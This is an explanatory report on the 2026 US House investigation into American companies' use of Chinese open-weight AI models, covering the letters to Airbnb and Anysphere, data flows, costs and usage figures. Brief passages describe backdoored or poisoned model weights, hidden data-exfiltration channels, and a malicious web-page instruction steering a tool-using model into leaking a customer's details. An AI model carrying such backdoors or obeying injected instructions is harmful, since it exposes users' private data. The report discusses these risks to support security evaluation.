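# The 2026 US House investigation of American companies that use Chinese AI models

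## The committees, their powers and the terms of the dispute

In 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the Committee on Homeland Security, jointly investigated why American companies build products on Chinese artificial intelligence models, and the risks of doing so. In April they wrote to Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, and in July to DoorDash, the food delivery platform. On November 20 the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report based on company documents, written answers, classified briefings and closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics. According to the accompanying release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees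 examined where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them. They also asked whether the United States has a good enough strategy for producing its own cheap, adaptable models, since price and adaptability were much of what drew the companies to the Chinese ones.

The investigation began on April 29, when the chairmen announced it and sent the first two letters (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). It drew wide notice only in July. The business news channel CNBC reported on it on July 8, according to a vendor's summary, Enterprise DNA's *Congress Probes Chinese AI Security Risks for Business* (2026). Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, which also retells CNBC's story, puts the launch in April. The letter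 to DoorDash followed on July 31, and the chairmen called it "a next step" in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). A footnote in the DoorDash letter dates the April letters to April 28, but the Airbnb letter is dated April 29.

### Two committees with different powers

The Committee on Homeland Security, which the House of Representatives established in January 2005, is a standing committee, so it can work on bills as well as investigate. Its chairman is Andrew Garbarino, a Republican from New York. House Rule XI sets out how committees operate, including their power to issue subpoenas, and Rule X divides subjects among them. The House's *House Committee on Homeland Security* lists this committee's subjects, which include overall homeland security policy and the cybersecurity work of the Department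 of Homeland Security.

The committees' letter to Airbnb (2026) cites both rules and quotes the part of Rule X that gives Homeland Security oversight of "all Government activities relating to homeland security". Read literally, that phrase does not cover a rental company's choice of chatbot, which is not a government activity. The connection is presumably that a committee judging whether federal law or federal cyber defenses need changing has a reason to find out which AI models private companies use. The chairmen argue along these lines in the committees' letter to DoorDash (2026), saying they want a factual record to inform "an effective federal approach".

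The Select Committee on the CCP is newer and temporary. Its chairman is John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan. *H. Res. 11* (2023) created the committee on January 10, 2023, and lets it investigate and recommend policy but gives it no authority to act on bills. *H. Res. 5* (2025) renewed it for the 119th Congress, which covers 2025 and 2026, and Speaker Mike Johnson kept Moolenaar as chairman (Speaker of the House, 2025).

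The chairmen cite House Resolution 5 as the authority for the Select Committee's part in the inquiry. The resolution defines the committee's investigative jurisdiction as "policy recommendations on countering" the economic, technological, security and ideological threats of the CCP. The chairmen's letters paraphrase this slightly more broadly, as jurisdiction over "matters relating to" countering those threats. The difference probably matters little in practice, because the committee has to gather facts before it can recommend policy. It can hold public hearings and issue subpoenas much as a standing committee can, according to *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Hudiburg, 2025). The House required the committee's findings and recommendations by December 31, 2026, and the joint report appeared just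 under six weeks earlier.

The partnership paired a committee devoted entirely to China, which cannot advance legislation, with one that can do so within its own field.

Only the two Republican chairmen signed the letters, which directed the companies' questions to majority staff. The ranking member of each committee, its senior member from the minority party, received a copy. These were Democrats Bennie Thompson of Homeland Security and Ro Khanna of the Select Committee. The copy line at the foot of a letter shows that they knew of it, but not whether they agreed or objected. Khanna separately wrote to the White House on July 9 about reports that its mobile app might contain software from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, according to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna Demands Answers on Reported Security Risks* (2026).

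### What a request letter can do

In every letter, the chairmen ask the company for documents and information by a certain date, and for an in-person briefing. These are requests, so a company that declines them has not defied an order. A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents, and the House can go to court to enforce one. For example, House Resolution 5 authorizes the chair of the Judiciary Committee to continue lawsuits over subpoenas to former Attorney General Merrick Garland and two Justice Department employees.

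A company that receives a request letter has to consider who signed it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Rules* allow the chair to issue a subpoena without a committee vote (Rule XII). He must notify the ranking member beforehand and, where practicable, consult that member at least 24 hours ahead, but he does not need the member's consent. The House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* give its chair subpoena power in a single sentence, though a formal report requires a majority vote at a meeting and time for members to file dissenting views. The two chairs, Garbarino and Moolenaar, could each have followed a refused request with a subpoena, as the companies' lawyers will have known.

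Subpoenas and letters requesting information are easy to confuse. The web address of Quartz's story about DoorDash contains the word "subpoena", but *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use* (Tolomia, 2026) correctly describes a letter requesting information. In the joint report, the chairmen say they use document requests and briefings, and in July they spoke of "productive discussions" with Airbnb and Anysphere. This suggests voluntary cooperation but does not entirely rule out a subpoena because, as Hudiburg notes, House rules do not require committees to announce the subpoenas they issue.

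The letters to Airbnb and DoorDash also each end with an instruction to preserve all paper and electronic documents and communications related to the letter's subject. Under this instruction, the company should stop destroying such records but does not have to send anything to Congress. Most large companies delete old email, chat messages and server logs on a schedule, and a company that receives such a letter would normally suspend the schedule for anything relevant. The instruction covers the whole subject of the letter, not only the records requested. If the committees later ask a more specific question or issue a subpoena, the records should still exist. A company that deleted them after receiving the letter would have trouble credibly claiming that the deletion was routine.

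### Open weights, fine-tuning and distillation

The models in dispute are language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Their abilities depend on numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its numerical weights for anyone to download. Smalley (2026) defines the term the same way in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record. Anyone with the file can run and modify the model. The training data usually stay private, so users don't get a full account of what went into it. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights, and customers generally reach the model through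 a service run by the developer or a cloud company.

Once a model has been downloaded, its developer cannot switch off the copy, change it or see how it is used, and other people cannot easily keep track of it either. This affects nearly all of the committees' concerns. In the foreword to the joint report, the chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers could locate and remove. They write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

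Much of that adapting is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. Suppose a rental platform has a hundred thousand old support conversations that ended well. Its engineers give the model the opening of a conversation, measure how likely it was to produce the human agent's actual reply, and adjust the weights to make that reply likelier. They repeat this across the whole collection. The resulting model answers more like the platform's best agents, though most of what it can do still comes from the original training. The platform can give it any name. Composer 2, the Anysphere model in the Cursor tool that prompted the committees' letter, was reportedly built on an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The committees call models of Chinese origin "PRC-developed", after the People's Republic of China, and the term includes versions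 that American companies have modified.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights, so it can distill a proprietary model through the same service that ordinary customers use. A developer that takes an existing model and trains it further on answers from a rival's model is doing both fine-tuning and distillation.

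Distillation is common and often uncontroversial, as when a company uses its own large model to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The chairmen accepted in their April announcement that it "can be a legitimate AI development technique". They object to distillation that uses fraudulent accounts or proxy networks (which disguise where requests come from), or that breaches access restrictions or an American company's terms of service. This is usually called "unauthorized distillation", though the chairmen call it "adversarial distillation" in the Airbnb letter.

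### One customer message, three ways of running the model

In the first of their requests to Airbnb, the committees ask whether the company reaches each Chinese model through an API, runs it on its own infrastructure or uses a third-party inference provider. Who can read a customer's text depends on this arrangement rather than on where the model comes from.

A guest who cannot get into a rented apartment might write to the platform's support chat that the door code does not work, giving the name on the booking and a phone number. Software on the platform's servers puts the message into a longer text called a prompt, which might also hold instructions on how to answer, the guest's earlier messages and the booking record, with the address and dates. The prompt then goes to whichever machine runs the model, and the reply comes back the same way. Encryption can protect the prompt while it travels,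 but in an ordinary commercial setup the machine has to work on the readable text, so whoever operates it can read the prompt and keep a copy.

Suppose first that the platform uses the Chinese developer's own API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Ana Ruiz's message goes to servers that the developer runs or rents. The platform, the developer and any intermediary that handles the readable text can all read it. Chinese authorities could also obtain it if they compelled the developer to hand it over. In the Airbnb letter, the committees cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law as the reason to expect that a company could not refuse. Moving the servers to another country would not fully answer this concern, because the developer would still be a Chinese company. The committees therefore ask where the servers are located and in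 which country each company in the chain is incorporated. They more or less concede that one door code reveals very little, but they worry about what many such fragments could reveal together.

An inference provider is a company that runs finished AI models on its own servers for paying customers. When the platform uses an American provider, it sends its prompts to that provider, which runs the same Chinese model from downloaded weights. The platform and the provider can read the guest's message, but the Chinese developer cannot, because it only published the weights and takes no part in the conversation. The provider's contract with the platform, and how well the provider follows it, determine how long the provider keeps the prompt and which employees or subcontractors may look at it.

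With self-hosting, the platform downloads the weights and runs them on servers it controls or rents. The guest's message stays inside systems the platform manages, where its authorized staff can read it. If the platform rents the servers, the cloud company that owns them may have some technical means of access, which the platform can limit by contract and by design. Neither the Chinese developer nor an inference provider receives the message.

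Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That description would fit servers operated by Airbnb itself or by an American provider. In either case, the committees accept that the arrangement substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

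The weights are the same in all three arrangements, and so are any tendencies or flaws left by the developer's training. The weights cannot open a network connection, but the software around them can, and companies increasingly let models use that software to search the web, send email or run code. If a self-hosted model has such tools, a flaw or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could cause it to send Ana Ruiz's details somewhere the platform never intended. The committees make a similar distinction in their letter to DoorDash, which says that running a model on one's own infrastructure "may mitigate certain data governance and vendor dependency risks" but leaves open how the model will behave once it has access to source code, development tools or other sensitive resources.

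## Why American companies took up Chinese models

American companies turned to Chinese models mainly to save money, and most of the growth came in 2026. The most widely quoted evidence is from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models from competing companies. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

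In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter, according to Quartz (2026), which summarized a CNBC report of July 7. The share averaged 11% over the twelve months before it surged. From February 8, 2026, it stayed above 30% every week and peaked at 46%.

Figures from later in July were higher still. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) gives 57% for one week of that month. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Chinese news item from July 20, reports a record of about 58%, triple the mid-January level. It also mentions a brief rise to 63% in the first week of July, so 58% can be a record only if it is an average over several weeks. CNBC's data may have ended just before the July jump, or CNBC may have counted differently.

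### How far OpenRouter represents American business

Companies usually go to OpenRouter to compare models or switch between them, and a bank that buys Anthropic's Claude under a direct contract does not appear in the data. OpenRouter's customers are therefore probably quicker than most companies to switch to a cheaper model. OpenRouter also counts tokens, not customers, so one startup running automated coding tools all night can outweigh many firms whose staff ask a chatbot a few questions a day. Low prices may themselves raise Chinese models' share, since a company that pays a tenth as much per token can afford to use more tokens.

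*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that programming and technology made up 39% of the use of Chinese open-weight models in 2025, measured in tokens. About a third went to roleplay, meaning stories and conversations with invented characters. These figures cover users worldwide, and American companies presumably do less roleplay. The study acknowledges that its data leave out models that people run on their own machines.

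Ramp, which sells expense-management software, can see which AI services its customers pay for. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%, and both were still rising. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

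Ramp's 6.1% does not measure how many companies use Chinese models either, because those platforms also serve American and European models, and a company that runs Qwen on servers it already rents would probably not show up. But Ramp counts each business once, however many tokens it uses, and by that measure Chinese models still played a minor role. Both sets of numbers can be right, because a fairly small group of heavy, cost-conscious users could send most of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models while the typical American company kept paying Anthropic or OpenAI.

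### The chairmen's figure of 30 percent

The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) used a much broader statistic in their April 29 letter to Anysphere. They wrote that Chinese models reportedly accounted for an estimated 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 and 30% by the end of 2025. In a footnote, they cited a February 2026 post by Farhan Kabir on Medium, a website where anyone can publish.

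The numbers almost certainly come from OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens and found that the weekly share of Chinese open-weight models was as low as 1.2% in late 2024. It reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025 and averaged about 13% over the whole year.

Several other writers presented this result as global. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* names the OpenRouter study but calls the result a global share. According to New Kerala's *China's AI growth raises security, economic concerns* (2026), by April 2026 an analysis in the online magazine War on the Rocks was giving the figures as 1% and nearly 30% of "global workloads". The chairmen present Chinese models' lowest week and best weeks on one marketplace as the start and end of a worldwide trend.

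Nobody could calculate the worldwide figure from public data, because it would require token counts from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the cloud companies, the Chinese developers and everyone who runs a model privately. Researchers have tried other measures. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), for example, tracked visits to American and Chinese chatbot websites in 135 countries. Website visits would miss nearly all the use that concerns the committees, because a company's software connects to a model without opening the chatbot's website.

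The chairmen hedged with "reportedly" and "estimated", and they were right that use was growing fast. But the letter does not indicate that the 30% figure covers one marketplace, or that the year's average was less than half as high.

### What the models cost

The usual figure for the price gap comes from Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter. He told CNBC that open Chinese models were "60% to 90% cheaper" than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Quartz reported. Published prices roughly match that range, though some gaps are wider. In July, a million tokens of output from Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model, cost $50, according to Gordon. The same amount cost $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 (70% less), $4.40 from GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (91% less), and $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro (98% less).

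Companies pay for the text they send to a model as well as the text it generates. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request on OpenRouter in late 2025 had about 6,000 tokens of input, including instructions and background documents, and 400 of output. At that size, a company's support assistant that answers a million messages a month would use about 6 billion input tokens and 400 million output tokens.

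On June 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page listed the model at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. On August 23, DeepSeek listed V4-Pro at $0.435 and $0.87, and its smaller V4-Flash at $0.14 and $0.28. Both DeepSeek models' prices were unchanged from July.

| Model | Input cost | Output cost | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
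| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $2,610 | $348 | $2,958 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $840 | $112 | $952 |

The company would save about 93% with V4-Pro and nearly 98% with V4-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also cost $5 per million input tokens, according to Park, so input alone would cost $30,000 with that model too.

Discounts for repeated text lower all of these bills. If 4,000 of the 6,000 input tokens are the same instructions each time, the provider can store them and charge less to reread them. With Anthropic's maximum discount of 90%, and ignoring any charge for storage, the Opus bill falls to $22,000. DeepSeek charges less than half a cent per million stored tokens, so the V4-Pro bill falls to about $1,230 and the gap widens slightly in proportion. Anthropic lists its later Opus 5.5 at lower prices, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, which would bring the undiscounted bill to $32,000.

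These sums assume that both models need the same number of tokens and do the job equally well. They also use DeepSeek's own API prices, and an American host may charge different prices. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* lists further costs for engineering, monitoring, compliance reviews and switching models again later. For a company with a $4,000 bill, a few weeks of an engineer's time could cost as much as the company would save in a year.

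### Why they are cheaper

Gordon gives several explanations. Electricity costs less in China than in much of the United States, and some Chinese models can run on cheaper Chinese chips. American export controls have kept the most powerful chips from Chinese developers, who have had to get more out of weaker hardware. Some developers also accept thin profits to win customers.

In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek's API business kept about 83% of its revenue after the direct costs of providing the service, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarizes. The company still lost money overall, but it apparently sold tokens for more than they cost to produce, so thin margins do not seem to explain its prices.

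When an American provider runs the model in an American data center, its costs are low because the weights are free and the model is efficient to run. Chinese electricity and chips make no difference. Ameya Kanitkar, cofounder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Gordon that the only costs that matter in that case are "GPUs and energy" (GPUs are the chips that run the model). Anthropic has to charge enough to recover its research spending, while a company hosting Kimi has no such spending to recover. Any competitor can also download the same weights and offer a lower price.

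Giving the weights away can still benefit the developer. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

Open-weight models appeal to companies for reasons besides price. A company can fine-tune the model, and it needn't worry that a supplier will use its data to train a competing product. The legal software company Harvey, which had previously customized American models, built a new model on Kimi K3, Nolan reported in August. Harvey said the new model outperformed leading American models on complex legal work. The US government also gave companies a reason to keep an alternative ready. In June, OpenAI held back several models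 under government pressure, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration led to temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models.

### The companies that made it public

Airbnb was among the first large American companies to talk about using a Chinese model. In October 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said it was relying on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb used the model in a customer service agent it had launched that year. Chesky later said that Airbnb sent no data to the models' developers, according to Rest of World's *US Companies Increasingly Turn To Cheaper Chinese AI* (2026).

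Anysphere was less open about which models it built on. In November 2025, The Wire China (2025) reported that a new coding tool in Cursor tended to switch into Chinese characters, and that many people in the industry suspected it was built on a Chinese model. On March 19, 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, advertising "frontier-level coding intelligence". In reported test results, it beat leading American models at about a tenth of the running cost. The company said it had trained a base model further but did not say which one.

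An outside developer found within hours that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP. Requests to an API normally include a label specifying which model to use, and the developer found one in Cursor's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Anysphere then confirmed that it had used Kimi, and cofounder Aman Sanger said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

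Building on Kimi was an ordinary use of an open-weight model. But Anysphere had left out information its customers might have wanted, and Cursor had more than a million daily users. The omission also affects the adoption figures, because a company that paid for Cursor could be using a model of Chinese origin without knowing it, and its expense records would show only a payment to Cursor.

By June 2026 some executives were openly recommending the switch. Flo Crivello, founder of Lindy, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the company had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll for over two dozen people. He moved all of Lindy's traffic to DeepSeek-V4 through an American provider. "It was just 10x cheaper," he said, estimating the savings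 in the millions of dollars. That ratio is plausible, since Opus 4.8 costs about 13 times as much as V4-Pro in the example above.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote the same month that his company had halved its AI spending by steering more employees to Kimi and GLM, according to Gordon. DoorDash was also using Kimi for simpler coding work. The executives who gave these accounts had reason to be pleased with their decisions, and none published the bills. NPR found many companies wary of advertising their use of Chinese models because of the politics, so there are probably more cases than the public ones.

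Other companies decided that the savings were not worth it. Jon Gordner, whose startup Comment.io makes a document editor for programmers and AI agents, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth using if his team then spent two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a heavy discount to attract customers, and said he would look at Chinese models once the discounts ended. Experts told NPR that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind the best American ones. That gap matters much more for difficult programming than for sorting email.

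Some government departments had banned Chinese models such as DeepSeek, but use by US companies "is not prohibited", according to a July CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. Z.ai has been on a Commerce Department trade blacklist since 2025, but the list restricts what Americans may export to Z.ai and does not in itself forbid them to use a model that Z.ai has published.

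## April 2026: the letters to Airbnb and Anysphere

Before the committees questioned private companies about Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee had been examining the government's own purchases. On March 17, 2026, its cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the Chinese robot maker Unitree and similar firms. One stated aim was to judge whether federal purchasing safeguards were good enough (*Subcommittee Hearing on National Security Risks Posed by PRC Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

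Much of the hearing was about robots and drones. The witnesses came from the training-data supplier Scale AI, the robot maker Boston Dynamics, a trade association for uncrewed vehicles and the Council on Foreign Relations. But Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, brought up language models. He said DeepSeek appeared to have trained its model on the outputs of American ones, and he asked about its censorship of topics such as Tiananmen Square. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026), he proposed investing in American alternatives, improving cybersecurity and ending federal funding for risky Chinese platforms.

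Max Fenkell of Scale AI wanted Congress to regulate how people use AI, much as the law punishes the malicious use of a laptop but doesn't restrict the laptop itself. "The right model governs outputs, not inputs," Fenkell (2026) wrote in his testimony. He wasn't discussing rental platforms, but on that principle Congress would judge Airbnb's chatbot by what it does, and its underlying model's country of origin would matter much less.

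On April 23 the White House accused Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale. Six days later the two chairmen sent their letters, which they called "an initial step". They did not say what would come next, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

### The eight requests to Airbnb

The chairmen based their letter to Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, on his October 2025 remark that Qwen was "fast and cheap". They wrote that he was relying on it "over American alternatives", which overstated what had been reported at the time. Chesky had said in the same interview that Airbnb's customer service agent used 13 models, only one of them from Alibaba, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

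The letter lists three dangers: censorship, weak safeguards and the exposure of customers' data. The chairmen tied the data exposure to API access, but nothing in the letter suggests they knew whether Airbnb used an API. Moolenaar was less careful in public, saying in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that Chinese AI companies "could turn over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere". A developer collects no such data from a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers.

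In their first request, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China asked Airbnb to identify every Chinese model that it or an affiliate had deployed, tested, piloted or begun evaluating, along with each model's version, developer, business purpose and means of access. The answer would show whether Chinese models had spread beyond customer service. Airbnb could have met this request fairly easily, because the committees wanted only "documents sufficient to identify" the models, and a good internal list might be enough. In several other requests, they asked for "all documents and communications" on a subject, which means searching years of email and chat.

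The committees asked Airbnb for a complete technical description of how information travels from Airbnb to the provider of any Chinese model it accessed by API. The request covered source code, internal business logic and employees' messages as well as customer data. The committees also asked Airbnb to name every company and server location along the way and to indicate which companies fall under Chinese law.

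A company that only runs downloaded weights has no such pathway and could say so in one line. It would first need to check its past experiments, because engineers often try a model through the developer's API before installing it, and the request makes no exception for tests. If an American inference provider ran Qwen for Airbnb, guests' messages would also leave Airbnb's systems. Read literally, the pathway request would not cover this arrangement, because the committees had listed it separately from API access in their first request.

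The committees asked for communications with the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), or with any intermediary acting for them. The request covered licensing, deployment, hosting, data handling, data retention and commercial terms. Such messages could include, for example, a negotiated discount or a promise about how long a developer keeps customer data.

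This request probably yielded little, because a company can usually download an open-weight model and accept its published license without contacting the developer. Airbnb later told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, IANS reported. It could still have had correspondence the committees wanted, such as a message from an engineer asking Alibaba for help with deployment.

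The committees asked Airbnb how much customer and employee data Chinese models had handled since the company first used them, broken down by model, month and type of data, such as booking records, payment metadata and support conversations. The request applies in full to downloaded models run on Airbnb's own servers, because it covers data "transmitted to or processed by" the models, and a downloaded model still processes every message it receives.

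The resulting number would measure reliance better than exposure. A million support messages sent to Alibaba's servers would count the same as a million handled on Airbnb's own, though the privacy risks are very different. The monthly breakdown would show how quickly Airbnb's dependence was growing, which public figures could not. By May, Airbnb's agent could handle 70% of customer service tickets, but it used 13 models, and nobody outside the company could tell how much of that work Qwen did.

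**Security evaluation of the weights.** The committees asked whether Airbnb had conducted an independent security evaluation of each model's weights before deployment, and requested any results. This request also applies to a company that runs the weights itself, if anything more strongly, because the company has the file and could have tested it, while an API customer never sees the weights.

Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way an engineer reads a program, so evaluators mostly run the model and watch what it does. For example, they might try to trick it into revealing another guest's booking. The committees did not define "independent", which could mean that Airbnb tested the model itself instead of relying on Alibaba's tests, or that an outside firm tested it.

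The committees also asked Airbnb for every document on the risk that someone had tampered with the model weights. They listed backdoors (hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present), poisoned parameters, hidden ways of sending data out and deliberately weakened safeguards. If Airbnb had not commissioned an audit for tampering, they asked it to say whether anyone had discussed that decision and to hand over records of the discussion.

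This makes it harder to answer with just "no". A company that had never considered backdoors would have to admit it, and one that had considered an audit and rejected it would have to produce the emails. The committees asked about the "deployed" weights, and Airbnb's fine-tuned versions differ from the ones Alibaba published, so a clean audit of the original Qwen would cover only part of what Airbnb was running.

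**Origin of the training data.** The committees asked for any assessment of what data the developers had used, including whether they had distilled American models or broken American companies' terms of service. Airbnb had no access to the training data, so it could rely on little beyond the developers' technical papers and news reports. The letter contains no specific evidence that Alibaba distilled any model. If Airbnb had no assessment to provide, the committees would have learned that it had not looked into the question, but nothing about how Alibaba trained Qwen.

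**Comparisons with other models.** The committees also requested all internal analyses comparing Chinese models with others "on any dimension", including speed, cost, legal risk and geopolitical exposure. They specifically mentioned board presentations and executive briefings. This request applies regardless of how Airbnb ran the models.

The request for internal comparisons was probably the most useful for learning why American companies choose Chinese models. Chesky had given a reason in three words, but the comparisons would show which American models Airbnb had tried and how far they fell short. They would also show whether anyone had considered security when choosing the model or only after the letter arrived. The appropriate policy would depend on whether Airbnb chose a Chinese model to save a few cents per conversation or because no American open-weight model could do the job.

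### How the Anysphere letter differed

The letter to Anysphere's chief executive, Michael Truell, is longer and more pointed, with six numbered requests and fifteen lettered parts. One request deals with Composer 2, and most of the others cover Cursor as a whole. The two committees had firmer grounds for suspicion with Anysphere than with Airbnb. Moonshot, which made the Kimi model that Composer 2 is built on, was one of three Chinese developers that American AI companies had publicly accused of distillation in February, and Alibaba was not among them.

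The committees asked how Anysphere had chosen Kimi K2.5, which other models it had considered and what risks it had weighed. They also asked for any discussions, including messages among employees, officers and board members, about whether and when to tell customers, investors and regulators where the model came from.

Those messages could show whether the omission was an oversight, as cofounder Aman Sanger seemed to suggest when he called it "a miss", or whether employees had proposed naming Kimi before the launch on March 19 and managers had decided against it. The inclusion of investors matters because they might have valued Anysphere differently if they thought it had built its model from scratch. The chairmen did not cite any law that required Anysphere to name the base model.

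They also asked Anysphere about its business ties much more broadly. Airbnb had to produce only communications about the models it used, while Anysphere had to produce everything on any direct or indirect relationship with a Chinese company, or with any company that Chinese entities owned, controlled or "materially funded". The examples included ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, along with their investors and agents. The request might cover an ordinary investment by a fund with Chinese backers.

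### Other people's code

Unlike Airbnb, which uses Chinese models on its own customers' messages, Anysphere sells a tool, Cursor, that other companies use on their most valuable files. When a programmer asks Cursor to fix a bug, it may read the surrounding files, the earlier conversation and an index of the whole project. The chairmen pointed out that this material can include encryption code, login systems and fixes for security flaws that are not yet public. They wrote that Cursor had more than 50,000 business customers and that over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had adopted it.

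This probably explains why the committees asked Anysphere for the full path of all user content through Cursor, from collection to deletion, whether or not it involved API access or a Chinese model. They also asked for the corporate parent and location of every company that handles the content. A reply that Anysphere only ran downloaded weights would not have answered these requests.

The committees also asked for Anysphere's contracts with every inference provider, cloud company and subcontractor that handles users' code, and asked it to point out any clause that lets the supplier keep the code or train on it. As worded, the request also covers American suppliers, including any American AI developer whose models Cursor offers. When asking about the hosting of Kimi K2.5, the committees named one company, the American inference provider Fireworks AI. If Fireworks ran the model, its contract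 would show what it was allowed to do with users' code.

The chairmen were particularly concerned about government and defense work. They noted that Cursor had SOC 2 Type II certification, which requires an outside auditor to check a company's security controls over a period of time. But they found no indication in its public materials that it had FedRAMP authorization, the federal government's approval for cloud services, or that it met the rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information or export-controlled technical data. They asked Anysphere to determine where customers might be using Cursor for work covered by such rules, and to explain how it had warned them of the product's limits.

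These are reasonable questions about a coding tool, but they have little to do with China, because a version of Cursor running only American models would need the same approvals. The chairmen gave no example of an agency or defense contractor using Composer 2 on restricted code. Cursor had so many large companies as customers that some defense contractors quite possibly used it, but the committees did not know whether any had used it on restricted projects.

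The chairmen similarly read too much into Cursor's partnership with Chainguard, an open-source security company. Cursor announced on April 21 that it would steer its AI toward software components that Chainguard had checked. The chairmen took this as an "apparent acknowledgment" that AI coding tools can pull in unsafe components faster than people can review them. This is a real problem, but American models can cause it just as easily.

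In their final request, the committees asked what Anysphere had done, or intended to do, to reach five goals. These included keeping all user data away from servers in China or under Chinese jurisdiction, and telling users, while a model was processing their data, which model it was and which country it came from. They also included checking base models for tampering before deployment and disclosing the full origin of every model in Anysphere's products. The chairmen did not claim that the law already required a country-of-origin notice, but by asking for Anysphere's plans, they let the company know what they thought it should do.

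The committees asked Airbnb, but not Anysphere, for a month-by-month count of the data that Chinese models had processed and a list of every Chinese model the company had tried. The missing list matters because people in the industry had suspected since November 2025 that an earlier Cursor tool used a Chinese model. The committees could still have learned whether it did through their request for security tests, which covered any Chinese model in Cursor's products and required Anysphere to explain why if it had done no testing.

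### The May deadlines and the companies' responses

Both companies had until May 13 to send documents and written answers, and until May 20 to give an in-person briefing. Two weeks is very little time to collect "all documents and communications" on half a dozen subjects. The chairmen invited each company to discuss the scope of the requests with committee staff and to raise any concerns promptly.

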